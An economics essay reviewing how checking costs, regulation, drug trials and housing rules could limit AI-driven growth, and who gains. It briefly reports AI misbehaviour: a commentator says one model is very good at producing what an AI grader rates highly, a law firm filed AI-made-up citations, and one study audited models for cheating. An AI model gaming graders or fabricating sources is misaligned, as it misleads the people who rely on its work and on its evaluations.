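Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task. The cost of having AI do the task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result is

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience.

The feedback delay is how long it takes for the quality of work to become clear. A programmer sees some errors within milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was good. Experience makes checking easier because experts can often tell early how something will turn out.

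Suppose mistakes in a task take 40 hours to show up. A novice who earns $50 an hour needs all 40 hours to check the work, which costs $2,000. An expert with ten times the experience, who earns $200 an hour, can check it in 4 hours for $800. A firm willing to spend $1,000 hires the expert. But if AI produces so much work that experts' wages rise to $600 an hour, an example of the Baumol effect, the expert's check costs $2,400, which is more than the firm is willing to spend.

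The firm may use the AI's work anyway, because it keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk. In the model, unverified work uses resources and adds nothing useful to output. That assumption is too harsh for many tasks. For example, unchecked translations that are right 99% of the time are still worth having. The assumption fits better when a rare mistake can do great damage.

Catalini and colleagues call verification the "ultimate weak link". They argue that even if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, essential human oversight, will prevent runaway growth. Their equations don't impose such a strict limit. They set the elasticity of substitution (σ) between human judgement and measurable work at one, so output has no ceiling. If the two have equal weight, a hundredfold rise in verified AI work makes the combined workforce ten times as effective without any extra human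 checking. The equations also assume that the share of AI's work that is verified doesn't depend on its volume. If people can afford to check 40% of tasks, 40% of AI's work adds to output, however much AI does.

Even if checking did have to grow in proportion to output, the 1% would let output grow 100-fold if everyone could move into checking, or fivefold if only one worker in twenty had the expertise. The limit on output therefore depends as much on how many people can check the work as on the share of work that needs checking.

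That number could fall. In the model, people become experts through education and practice, and firms remove the practice when they automate junior work. If practice has a weight of 0.7 and falls by 90%, expertise eventually falls by 80%. If simulated practice replaced half of the lost practice, expertise would fall by about a third. The decline would be slow, though. If expertise depreciates by 5% a year, half of the decline takes 14 years, and AI may have become much better at checking by then.

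Catalini and colleagues don't think AI should check AI, because the two could share blind spots. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of its tasks wrong. A checker that independently catches nine errors in ten leaves 1% of the tasks wrong. If similar training makes the checker miss six errors in ten, 6% stay wrong, and a second copy of the checker may find few of them. Shared blind spots are a good reason not to rely on copies of one model, but a weaker argument against tests that work in a different way, such as running code or measuring a bridge.

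The model also treats a check as ordinary machine work once someone can turn it into a reliable test. Human verification therefore covers only what machines can't yet check. This makes it scarce partly by definition, so the useful question is how much of it will remain.

### What checking costs at work

Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that generative AI creates a burden of checking that earlier digital tools mostly avoided. A spreadsheet could carry a typing error through a whole budget, but its arithmetic was reliable, and a search engine didn't make up the books it listed. Generative AI can produce a false claim that looks just like a true one, so the person checking it needs much of the knowledge that the AI was supposed to replace.

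Frey calls this the verification tax. The net gain is the time AI saves on a draft minus the time someone spends checking it. If a memo used to take an hour and checking the AI's version takes 15 minutes, the worker becomes at most four times as productive, however fast the AI is. If the worker has to reconstruct the reasoning, which takes 70 minutes, writing the memo without AI would have been quicker. But firms already check what junior staff write, so only the additional checking should count as a tax.

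Frey illustrates a failed check with the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed an emergency motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court with citations that AI had made up. The opposing lawyers found the errors.

Frey compares two studies with opposite results. In a large field study of customer support, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average, with much larger gains for novices and little gain for the most experienced workers. Support questions are fairly standard, so workers could easily tell whether an answer was good. In METR's randomised trial, AI made experienced open-source programmers about 19% slower when working on their own projects. Frey attributes this largely to time spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting.

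METR's trial covered 16 programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers used tools from early 2025, so the 19% slowdown is a poor estimate of the effect of today's AI. They also believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, a finding that may stay relevant for longer. People can evidently misjudge how much time they spend on prompting and checking, which makes surveys of AI's benefits hard to trust.

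Programmers now produce far too much code to review in the old way. If an Anthropic engineer spent one hour a day reading code in 2024, reading the roughly eightfold volume of 2026 at the same speed would take the whole working day. The company must be relying on automated tests, AI reviewers or much lighter reading. Review hasn't stopped the code from entering the codebase, but we can't tell from the number of lines whether more mistakes entered with it.

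Gans and Goldfarb offer a more hopeful account in their O-ring model, because workers can spend the time that AI saves on checking.

Suppose a lawyer has nine hours for a brief and divides them equally between research, drafting and checking. Suppose also that three hours on a task achieves 75% of perfect quality, four and a half hours achieves 82%, and nine hours achieves 90%. Multiplying the three qualities gives the value of one brief:

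| Who does what | Quality of AI's work | Quality of the lawyer's work | Value of the brief, as a share of a perfect one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer does all three tasks | none used | 75% on each | 42% |
| AI drafts | 65% | 82% on each | 44% |
| AI drafts | 75% | 82% on each | 50% |
| AI researches and drafts | 75% on each | 90% on checking | 51% |
| AI researches and drafts | 95% on each | 90% on checking | 81% |

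In the second row, AI drafts worse than the lawyer did, but the firm still gains because the lawyer does the other two tasks better. In the last two rows, the lawyer does the same checking, but it adds 60% more value when the AI's work is better. This is why Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise while automation is partial and that adding up the tasks AI can do overstates job losses. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together, even if the technology improves smoothly, so a long period with little automation could end suddenly.

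This result depends on how much work there is. If the lawyer in the last row used AI to produce ten briefs instead of one, each would get 54 minutes of checking instead of nine hours. On the same assumptions, the quality of the checking would fall to about 47%, but the ten briefs together would still be worth about five times as much as the single brief. A firm would be tempted to produce all ten. But the formula treats a bad brief as worth less than a good one, never as harmful. If a bad brief could lose the case and the client, the firm would regret producing all ten.

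### When success can be measured

Mathematics shows how easy checking can become. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After several years, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of it. Software could already check proofs, but Hales and a team of collaborators then needed more than a decade of expert work to write this one in a form that software could verify.

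AI now does much of that preparation. OpenAI released its October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version for the proof checker Lean. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentioned the announcement of a Lean proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Lean applies fixed rules of logic, so its verdict doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on how convincing it looks, which avoids the problem of shared blind spots.

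Mathematicians still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they wanted to prove. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals zero by default. A careless definition could also make a difficult statement easy to prove. But mathematicians only have to read the statement and its definitions, which may fill a few pages, instead of a proof that fills hundreds. They also still decide which theorems are worth proving.

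The same method works for software if somebody can state exactly what it should do. That is possible for a sorting routine or a cryptographic protocol, but much harder for a program that draws up a hospital rota the nurses will consider fair.

Physics problems with known answers are also easy to check. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, describes a test with 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics that would each take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 98% correctly, at an average cost of less than $3 a problem.

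Doctors have to decide what to find out before they can give an answer. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study in which Microsoft AI's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% correct | 36% correct, with reference materials |
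| More typical emergency cases | 80% correct | 47% correct |

In the hard cases, the AI was 47 percentage points more accurate than the physician. A physician who checked the AI by making a separate diagnosis, and overruled it whenever the two differed, would lose that whole advantage, because the final diagnosis would always be the physician's. Human checking adds value only if the person knows something that the AI doesn't, or can recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

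A physician at a bedside may well notice that the patient looks much sicker than the notes suggest, or suspect that they are hiding how much they drink. Simulated cases leave this out, and they all have a known correct diagnosis. The generalists also had no specialist to consult, though they would in a hospital. The study is strong evidence that AI can choose questions and tests well, but weaker evidence that a hospital could do without the doctor.

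AI already has some research "taste" when experiments give quick results, though people expected this to be one of the last things it would learn. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the choice of experiments separately from the ability to carry them out. Either the AI being tested or a human expert described each experiment and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer ran the experiments in both cases. The eight tasks came from AI research, and each attempt had up to 40 hours on one advanced chip. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, and the AI competed against the best of their attempts.

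The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same result. Each of its attempts also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, which don't take speed into account, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Both trends suggest that people's advantage in choosing this kind of experiment is gone or soon will be.

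Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to verify and give fast feedback. They also used an AI auditor, based on Opus 5.5, to look for cheating, and people confirmed the cases it flagged. It flagged none of the final submissions from Opus 5.5 or the other current leading models, but this is less reassuring because a model was partly auditing its own work. The scores came from test data that the model couldn't see, which is a much safer check.

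### When nobody can measure success

AI does worse when it has to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, all written by an AI model. Four experienced researchers scored the proposals for each research question from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, chosen because a researcher was strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least two points.

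The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77%. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. In a rerun that Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The below-chance score could be bad luck, but nothing in the rerun suggests that general progress in AI has improved this kind of judgement.

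Before the discussions and the selection of clear cases, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The 77% applies only to pairs on which somebody had a strong and clear preference. It also measures agreement, not quality, because nobody has carried out the proposals to find out which were better. A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. So the study shows that AI doesn't share experts' preferences, but not how good those preferences are.

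Within the same field, AI does very well when success is measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known faults in AI models, including deception and flattery. Public benchmarks already measured these faults, so the agents could test whether each idea worked. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. Both studies are about AI safety, so the difference in results probably has more to do with feedback than with expertise.

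*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests AI models' research judgement against what researchers went on to do. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature in four fields as of 2025, and the study compared these with papers from 2026. The proposals covered the broad directions that each field took but rarely the concrete approaches. The ideas that matched no human paper could still have been good ones that researchers missed, but experts who reviewed the proposals without knowing where they came from rated those ideas the worst. Their ratings make that explanation less likely, although the experts couldn't know how the ideas would turn out either.

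Ordinary office work also requires people to work out what somebody wants. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to understand what the user wanted. He adds that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one person's opinion, but it describes the problem Catalini and colleagues expect when AI learns from a measure that only roughly matches what people want.

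If AI lacks a skill that people have, as may be true of some office work, better models should remove the bottleneck, and recent progress suggests this could happen quickly. Better models will help less if nobody can tell good choices from bad ones until years later. But people aren't necessarily much better than AI at these choices, so keeping them in charge doesn't remove the bottleneck either. Reliable feedback is scarce in such cases, and the only ways to get more of it are to wait for results or to find an earlier sign that predicts them.

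### When somebody has to answer for the result

A patient may want a doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis even if an AI is more accurate. Courts and regulators often want the same. Better AI doesn't remove this demand, because they want someone who can lose money, a licence or a reputation if the diagnosis is wrong.

The demand limits output only if a person has to look at each item. A lawyer who must personally approve every brief can get through only so many in a day. But a company can take responsibility for a million products that nobody inspected individually, as carmakers do for airbags. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to sell this kind of guarantee along with AI's work, and much of the profit to go to those that can bear the risk.

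An insurer could price the guarantee without checking each result. Suppose AI prepares a million tax returns a year, makes a serious mistake in one in 10,000, and each mistake costs $50,000. The insurer can expect 100 claims costing $5 million in total, or $5 a return, which is far less than a person would charge to read one.

The calculation changes if mistakes aren't independent. If a single flaw in the model caused a serious mistake in every return, the bill would be $50 billion, and few insurers could pay it. Insurers also can't set a price if mistakes take ten years to appear, since the AI will have changed many times by then. Catalini and colleagues therefore want firms to report incidents in a standard form and keep records of what their AI did. Frey also wants audit trails and clear standards for checking. Such records would let insurers cover more kinds of AI work without a person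 reading every result, but collecting enough of them would take time.

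## How far can regulation and real-world testing hold back supply?

An insurer might cover a million prescriptions written by AI, but in most places the law would still require a doctor to sign each one. Rules like this can keep an input scarce even after machines can supply it.

Some rules cap quantity. A city that issues 2,000 housing permits a year gets at most 2,000 new homes, however cheap building becomes. Other rules require a particular person's approval, such as a doctor's signature. In both cases the elasticity of substitution (σ) is effectively zero, because extra machine work can't replace a missing permit or signature.

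A compulsory wait, by contrast, delays each new drug without limiting the number of drugs. If every drug needs eight years of trials, companies can still run a thousand trials side by side. But the wait ties up money and slows any research that depends on knowing how the last drug turned out.

### From discovery to approval

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine (2026), which is developing the drug, says AI identified the protein the drug blocks and helped design the molecule. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports that the company chose the protein at the end of 2019. Chief executive Alex Zhavoronkov says the company can go from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of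 traffic".

Insilico Medicine gave the first dose in its final-stage trial in September 2026 and hopes for approval in September 2030. That would be almost 11 years after it chose the target protein. If finding the drug candidate took 18 months, finding it instantly would have shortened the whole process by only 14%.

Most drugs spend longer in the laboratory. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimated the typical time, cost and success rate of each stage of drug development, using data from 2000 to 2018.

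| Stage | Months until the next stage | Cost for one successful drug | Drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 | $12 million | 68% |
| Phase 1: safety, about 50 people per trial | 17 | $7 million | 60% |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, about 235 people | 27 | $21 million | 36% |
| Phase 3: confirmation, about 630 people | 26 | $89 million | 66% |
| Review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 16 | $3 million | 88% |
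| Whole process | 117 | $173 million, including studies after approval | 8.5% |

Making the laboratory and animal tests instant would reduce the total from 9.8 years to 7.2. Trials seem to take longer now. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* puts the time from phase 1 to approval at 10.5 years for 2011 to 2020, and IQVIA (2026), a health data company, reports a median of 10 years in 2025. IQVIA's figure for 2024 was 8.9 years, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), so there is no sign of steady improvement. The work before phase 1 often takes another 3 to 6 years, according to the review *AI in Drug Discovery*. If AI did all of that work instantly and trials still took ten years, the whole process would be 23% to 38% shorter.

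AI could reduce costs more than time. The $173 million in the table is only what a company spends on a drug that succeeds. Sertkaya and colleagues put the cost at $516 million once they include failed drugs, and $879 million once they also include the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Laboratory and animal tests account for 40% of the $879 million, because most early projects fail and the money spent on them is tied up longest. Making this stage free would cut the full cost to about $526 million.

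Cheaper discovery would also send more candidates into trials, where they would compete for patients. IQVIA reports that the median time to recruit patients rose to more than 16 months in 2025, largely because of the number of cancer trials. For rare diseases, the number of patients could become a stricter limit than trial length.

### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda has tested in nearly 3,000 patients. The FDA is expected to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Nimbus discovered the drug in 2020 using both machine learning and physics simulations, and its research president has said he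 wouldn't use the term "first AI-approved drug".

AI-designed drugs have done well in phase 1 trials. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that 80 to 90% of molecules from AI companies passed, well above the industry average. IQVIA puts the rate lower, at 75% for AI-enabled programmes at smaller companies over the latest three years. In phase 2, only about 40% passed, close to the historical rate. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and how it behaves in the body, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. AI therefore seems to have improved the design of molecules more than the choice of targets, although the analysis covered only about 60 molecules.

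The failures are consistent with this. Recursion's drug REC-994 had limited benefit in trials, and Exscientia stopped a programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that kind didn't work well. A Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS never got beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

Higher success rates would still matter a lot. By Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, one in eight drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market. With pass rates of 85% in phase 1 and 40% in phase 2, one in five would. If AI could double the phase 2 rate by choosing better targets, companies would need half as many patients in early trials for each approved drug.

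### Paperwork, patients and biology

Insilico's schedule for rentosertib, as Proffitt reports it, covers the four years from the first phase 3 dose to the hoped-for approval and shows how much of the remaining delay comes from each source.

| Step | Months | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting 320 patients | 26 | More hospitals, or wider rules on who can take part |
| Treating the last patient for a year | 12 | An early measurement that reliably predicts the result |
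| Analysing the results | 1 | Better software |
| Preparing the application | 3 | AI drafting |
| Regulator's review | 6 | More reviewers, or AI tools to help them |

Paperwork takes nine of the 48 months and treatment takes 12, but recruitment takes longer than either. The company expects to need about 50 hospitals, so each one would find a new patient only about every four months. Better software and simpler contracts with hospitals could help find patients, but the number of people with the disease would still limit recruitment.

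Deregulation can't shorten a year of treatment. A government could let the company sell rentosertib now, but doctors would know much less about it. The evidence so far comes from a 12-week trial with 71 patients. According to the medical news outlet AJMC, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo, but the margins of error overlapped. Some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver damage or diarrhoea.

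An early measurement can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming that this would prevent deaths. When researchers compared two of the drugs with a placebo, patients taking the drugs died more than twice as often as those taking the placebo. About 42% of drugs that enter phase 3 never reach the market, according to Sertkaya and colleagues. Some fail for commercial reasons, but without phase 3 many patients would be taking drugs that were useless or harmful.

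Delay harms people too. If a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, each year of unnecessary delay leads to 10,000 preventable deaths. Those deaths rarely attract as much attention as deaths from a drug that regulators should have rejected, so regulators have a reason to be too cautious.

Covid vaccines show how much time can be saved when everyone involved wants to move quickly. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the FDA authorised it that December. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of the 11 months in between. The process still took far less than ten years because governments paid for factories before the results were in, companies overlapped the trial stages, and 30,000 volunteers joined the main trial within three months. The virus was also spreading so quickly that a difference between vaccine and placebo soon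 appeared, which won't happen with a disease that develops over years.

The US has made some less drastic changes. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant based on early measurements, finish clinical development about three years sooner. In 2022 Congress ended the legal requirement for animal tests. In 2025 the FDA began offering selected companies a review in one to two months. Even an instant review would remove only 16 of the 117 months in the first table, so larger savings would have to come from faster recruitment, shorter gaps between trials, or early measurements that researchers have shown to be reliable.

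### Homes and power lines

More of the delay in housing and energy than in drug trials comes from choices that governments could change, because builders don't have to wait to see how patients respond to a treatment.

Suppose a home costs $300,000 to build and a plot costs $50,000. Where anyone can get a permit, competition keeps the price near $350,000. If robots and AI halve the cost of building, the price falls to $200,000 and more people can afford a home. But suppose another city allows only 2,000 new homes a year, and buyers already bid $800,000 for each. Halving the cost of building there changes neither the number of homes nor what people will pay, so the price stays at $800,000 and the value of a plot with a permit rises by $150,000.

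Relaxing a rule can increase supply substantially. In 2016 Auckland, New Zealand's largest city, allowed denser building on about three quarters of its residential land, and the number of new homes permitted roughly doubled within five years without the need for new construction technology.

Large energy projects often spend longer on permits than on construction. Developers proposed SunZia, a power line to carry wind energy from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 but didn't start building it until 2023. Construction takes about three years, so machines that could build the line overnight would shorten the roughly 20-year project by only 15%. Even with a permit, a project still has to wait for transformers or a grid connection.

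There were good reasons for some of the 17 years. The route had to avoid a missile range, and tribes and conservation groups objected to the damage it would do to a valley in Arizona. A permit process gives neighbours a way to object when a developer keeps the profits while they lose a landscape or put up with noise. Some environmental studies also have to last at least a year, because birds migrate and rivers flood at particular times, but that doesn't explain a 17-year delay. In 2023 the US Congress set a two-year limit for the most detailed federal environmental reviews, which had been taking about four and a half years on average.

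AI could shorten these reviews by drafting documents and checking plans against the rules, but it could also lengthen them. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* quotes the journalist Callum Williams's example of an opponent of new housing who uses AI to write a 1,000-page objection in five minutes. A planning officer who had to read every page, at two minutes each, would need about 33 hours. The officer could rely on an AI summary instead, but only if the law allowed it.

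### Work that needs a licence

About a fifth of American workers need a licence to do their jobs. Patients and clients often can't judge a doctor or lawyer until it is too late, so a licence offers them some protection, but it also limits how many people can do the work. A 2015 White House review found that licensing usually raised prices, while most studies found no improvement in quality. Those studies mostly compared stricter with looser licensing, so they don't show that unlicensed surgeons would be just as safe.

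Governments have let AI work alone on a few narrow medical tasks. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs without a specialist reading them. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the AI can work by itself. If a class had 100,000 renewals and each check took two minutes, doctors would spend about eight hours checking instead of more than 3,300. But in 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing psychotherapy.

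People can generally use AI to prepare their own legal cases, but a company that sells legal advice without a lawyer risks prosecution in most American states. In 2023 the company DoNotPay dropped a plan to have AI coach a defendant through a traffic hearing after warnings that it could be prosecuted. England has been more permissive. In 2025 its legal regulator authorised Garfield, a law firm that uses AI to recover debts of up to £10,000. Clients approve each step, and named solicitors remain responsible for the firm's work.

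Utah and England kept some protection without requiring a professional to do or approve every piece of work. If other governments follow them, licences will limit output much less than you would expect from the number of licensed jobs. Hospitals and law firms may insist on a professional's signature for fear of being sued, even where the law no longer requires one.

### Whether rules could prevent explosive growth

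Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because AI's economic and military value would give governments strong reasons to allow it. If two countries started equally rich and one grew 20% a year while the other grew 2%, the first would be about five times as rich as the second after a decade. Few governments would accept falling that far behind a rival.

England tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and textile machines from leaving the country. Smugglers got machines, workers and blueprints out anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. This shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from other countries, but it is weaker evidence about whether a country would limit its own use of one.

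Nuclear power suggests that countries sometimes hold back a technology that works. In 1974 France began a nuclear programme that supplied about three quarters of its electricity by 1990. The United States didn't follow, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. The Gradient notes that nuclear power's share of the world's energy has not grown since the 1990s. Regulation is only part of the reason. The two newest reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, cost about $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion, partly because the builders were using a new design and had little recent experience.

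Erdil and Besiroglu think that AI will be more like nuclear weapons, which spread despite treaties, than like nuclear power. The size of the potential gain from AI supports their view. Even if nuclear power had halved the cost of electricity, the direct gain would have been only about 1% of GDP, which is much easier to give up than a fivefold difference in income. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons after 80 years, so the comparison also shows that controls can slow a technology's spread.

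Regulation that slows growth in most countries might not be enough to hold back world supply. If a permissive country with 1% of the world's output grew 30% a year while everyone else grew 3%, it would produce half of the world's output after about 20 years. That growth would require chips and machinery that only a few countries can make, so those countries would have some control over it for a while.

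Some proposals would restrict advanced AI itself, for example by limiting the largest training runs. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and the public supports it. Erdil and Besiroglu expect limits on training runs to become harder to enforce as algorithms improve. They estimate that in computer vision, the computing power needed for a given result falls tenfold every two and a half years.

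The rules that already govern other industries could matter more than the new rules for AI that this debate concentrates on. They don't need an international agreement, because most rich countries have long had their own planning systems, drug regulators and professional licences. Competition from abroad also puts little pressure on some of them, such as planning rules, because a family that works in London can't live in a cheap house in Texas.

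Housing, energy, transport and health care together make up over a third of US GDP, according to The Gradient. If rules froze the output of exactly a third of the economy while everything else became unlimited, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that total output could rise at most threefold at σ = 0.5, and 1.6-fold at σ = 0.3. Workers couldn't ease the shortage by moving into the frozen industries, because the rules would fix those industries' output. Any explosive growth would then be brief, though the limit would hardly matter if σ were close to one.

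In practice, regulation doesn't freeze whole industries, and it is unclear how much it has slowed growth so far. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, describes research by Teresa Fort and colleagues. They find that firms get at least as many ideas per dollar of research as they used to, but that some economy-wide trend is holding back their growth. EIG lists regulation among the possible causes, along with an ageing population and the slower spread of ideas between firms. It also cites a study which found that federal regulation alone can't explain why the American economy has become less dynamic.

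Pressure to change the rules would increase as everything else became cheaper. If the rest of the economy became ten times as productive at σ = 0.5 and the regulated third stayed frozen, that third would rise from 33% of spending to 83%. Voters would notice that most of their money went on homes, energy, transport and health care. But owners of existing homes, power stations and licences would also have more to lose from reform. EIG cites evidence that leading firms are more likely to have political connections and less likely to innovate, so the pressure could take a long time to work.

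## Who gains when some goods become cheap and others stay scarce

When rules keep homes, energy and health care scarce while everything else becomes cheaper, these goods take up a larger share of spending. More income then goes to people who own homes, power stations and licences or who work in those industries. How much a family gains from AI therefore depends on what it buys, what it owns and how it earns its living.

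### Two household budgets

Suppose two households each spend $50,000 a year. The first spends a fifth of its budget on things AI could make very cheap, such as software, entertainment, online courses and tax advice. The second spends a twentieth on these, and nearly two thirds on rent and on care for a child and a grandparent.

| | Digital household | Care household |
|---|---|---|
| Digital goods and services | $10,000 | $2,500 |
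| Rent | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Care | $5,000 | $12,500 |
| Everything else | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Cost of the same purchases after digital prices fall 90% | $41,000 | $47,750 |
| Real gain | 22% | 4.7% |
| Real gain if digital goods become free | 25% | 5.3% |
| Real gain if digital prices fall 90% but rent and care rise 10% | 16% | −2% |

Neither household can save more than it used to spend on digital goods, so eliminating the last tenth of the price would add little. The gains are larger if people buy more of what has become cheap. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between digital goods and everything else is 0.5, a 90% price fall makes the first household 34% better off and the second 7%. Budgets like the second household's are more common among poorer people. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, housing makes up roughly 40% of spending in the poorest fifth of American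 households and 30% in the richest fifth.

The last row is the most worrying. If rent and care prices rise by 10%, the second household pays $3,250 more, which exceeds the $2,250 it saves on digital goods. Rents could rise because families can use what they save on digital goods to bid more for homes, and care prices could rise because carers' wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere (the Baumol effect).

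But higher rent hurts only tenants. If the second household owned its home outright, it would pay the rent to itself and come out 2% ahead. If its income came from care work and rose by 10%, it would be 8% better off even as a tenant.

### Three scenarios for wages and capital

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates how AI could divide income among different workers and the owners of capital by 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September, and Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) describes Korinek as Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies. Because Anthropic sells AI, the paper's assumptions deserve a close look. They are easy to find, and anyone can change them in an online version of the model.

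Korinek and colleagues use a task model with σ set to 0.5. In the model, AI can affect only tasks in "cognitive" occupations (including management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of workers. Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI can do, how often people use it for them, how much cheaper it makes them, and how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one. They do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

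| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work in which AI replaces the worker | none | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | 0% | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | 0% | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
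| Other wages, compared with no AI | 0% | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Net yearly return on capital | 6.5% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Capital's share rises partly because machines take over tasks and partly because people can't build machines fast enough. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what its owners can charge for it. In the model, the effect on the average wage is roughly

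wage gain = productivity gain − (capital share / labour share) × rise in the rental price of capital.

In the substantial scenario, AI can do 30% of tasks, people use it for 40% of those, and it lowers the cost of the tasks it is used for by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the three gives a productivity gain of 5.4%. If capital were plentiful, wages would rise by about that much. But the rental price of capital rises by 4.6%, and wages rise by only 1.9% in the exact solution.

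In the extreme scenario, total pay is almost exactly what it would have been without AI. Labour's share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third, so nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Cognitive occupations lose 31% of their total pay, and other occupations gain nearly the same amount. Unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 17.9%.

This scenario requires very fast adoption. By the paper's starting values, people did about 1.4% of all work with AI in mid-2026, so that share would have to grow more than 20-fold in three and a half years.

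The wage figures also depend on how quickly pay adjusts, which nobody can measure in advance. Korinek and colleagues assume that each year cognitive wages close half the gap to the level that would employ everyone. If wages adjusted at once, they would be 42% below their no-AI path, but cognitive unemployment would be only 2.6%. If they closed only a tenth of the gap each year, they would be 2.8% above that path, and cognitive unemployment would be 24%. The 11.5% fall is therefore much less certain than the conclusion that cognitive workers lose a great deal, whether through lower pay or unemployment.

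Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 about what they expect from AI. About a quarter thought AI could already build and maintain a software product. 52% expect that by 2030 it will be able to run a small online business without employees. 39% expect it to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, while 40% think it never will. The median respondent expects people to use AI for two fifths of what it can do, and thinks a worker displaced by AI will need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation.

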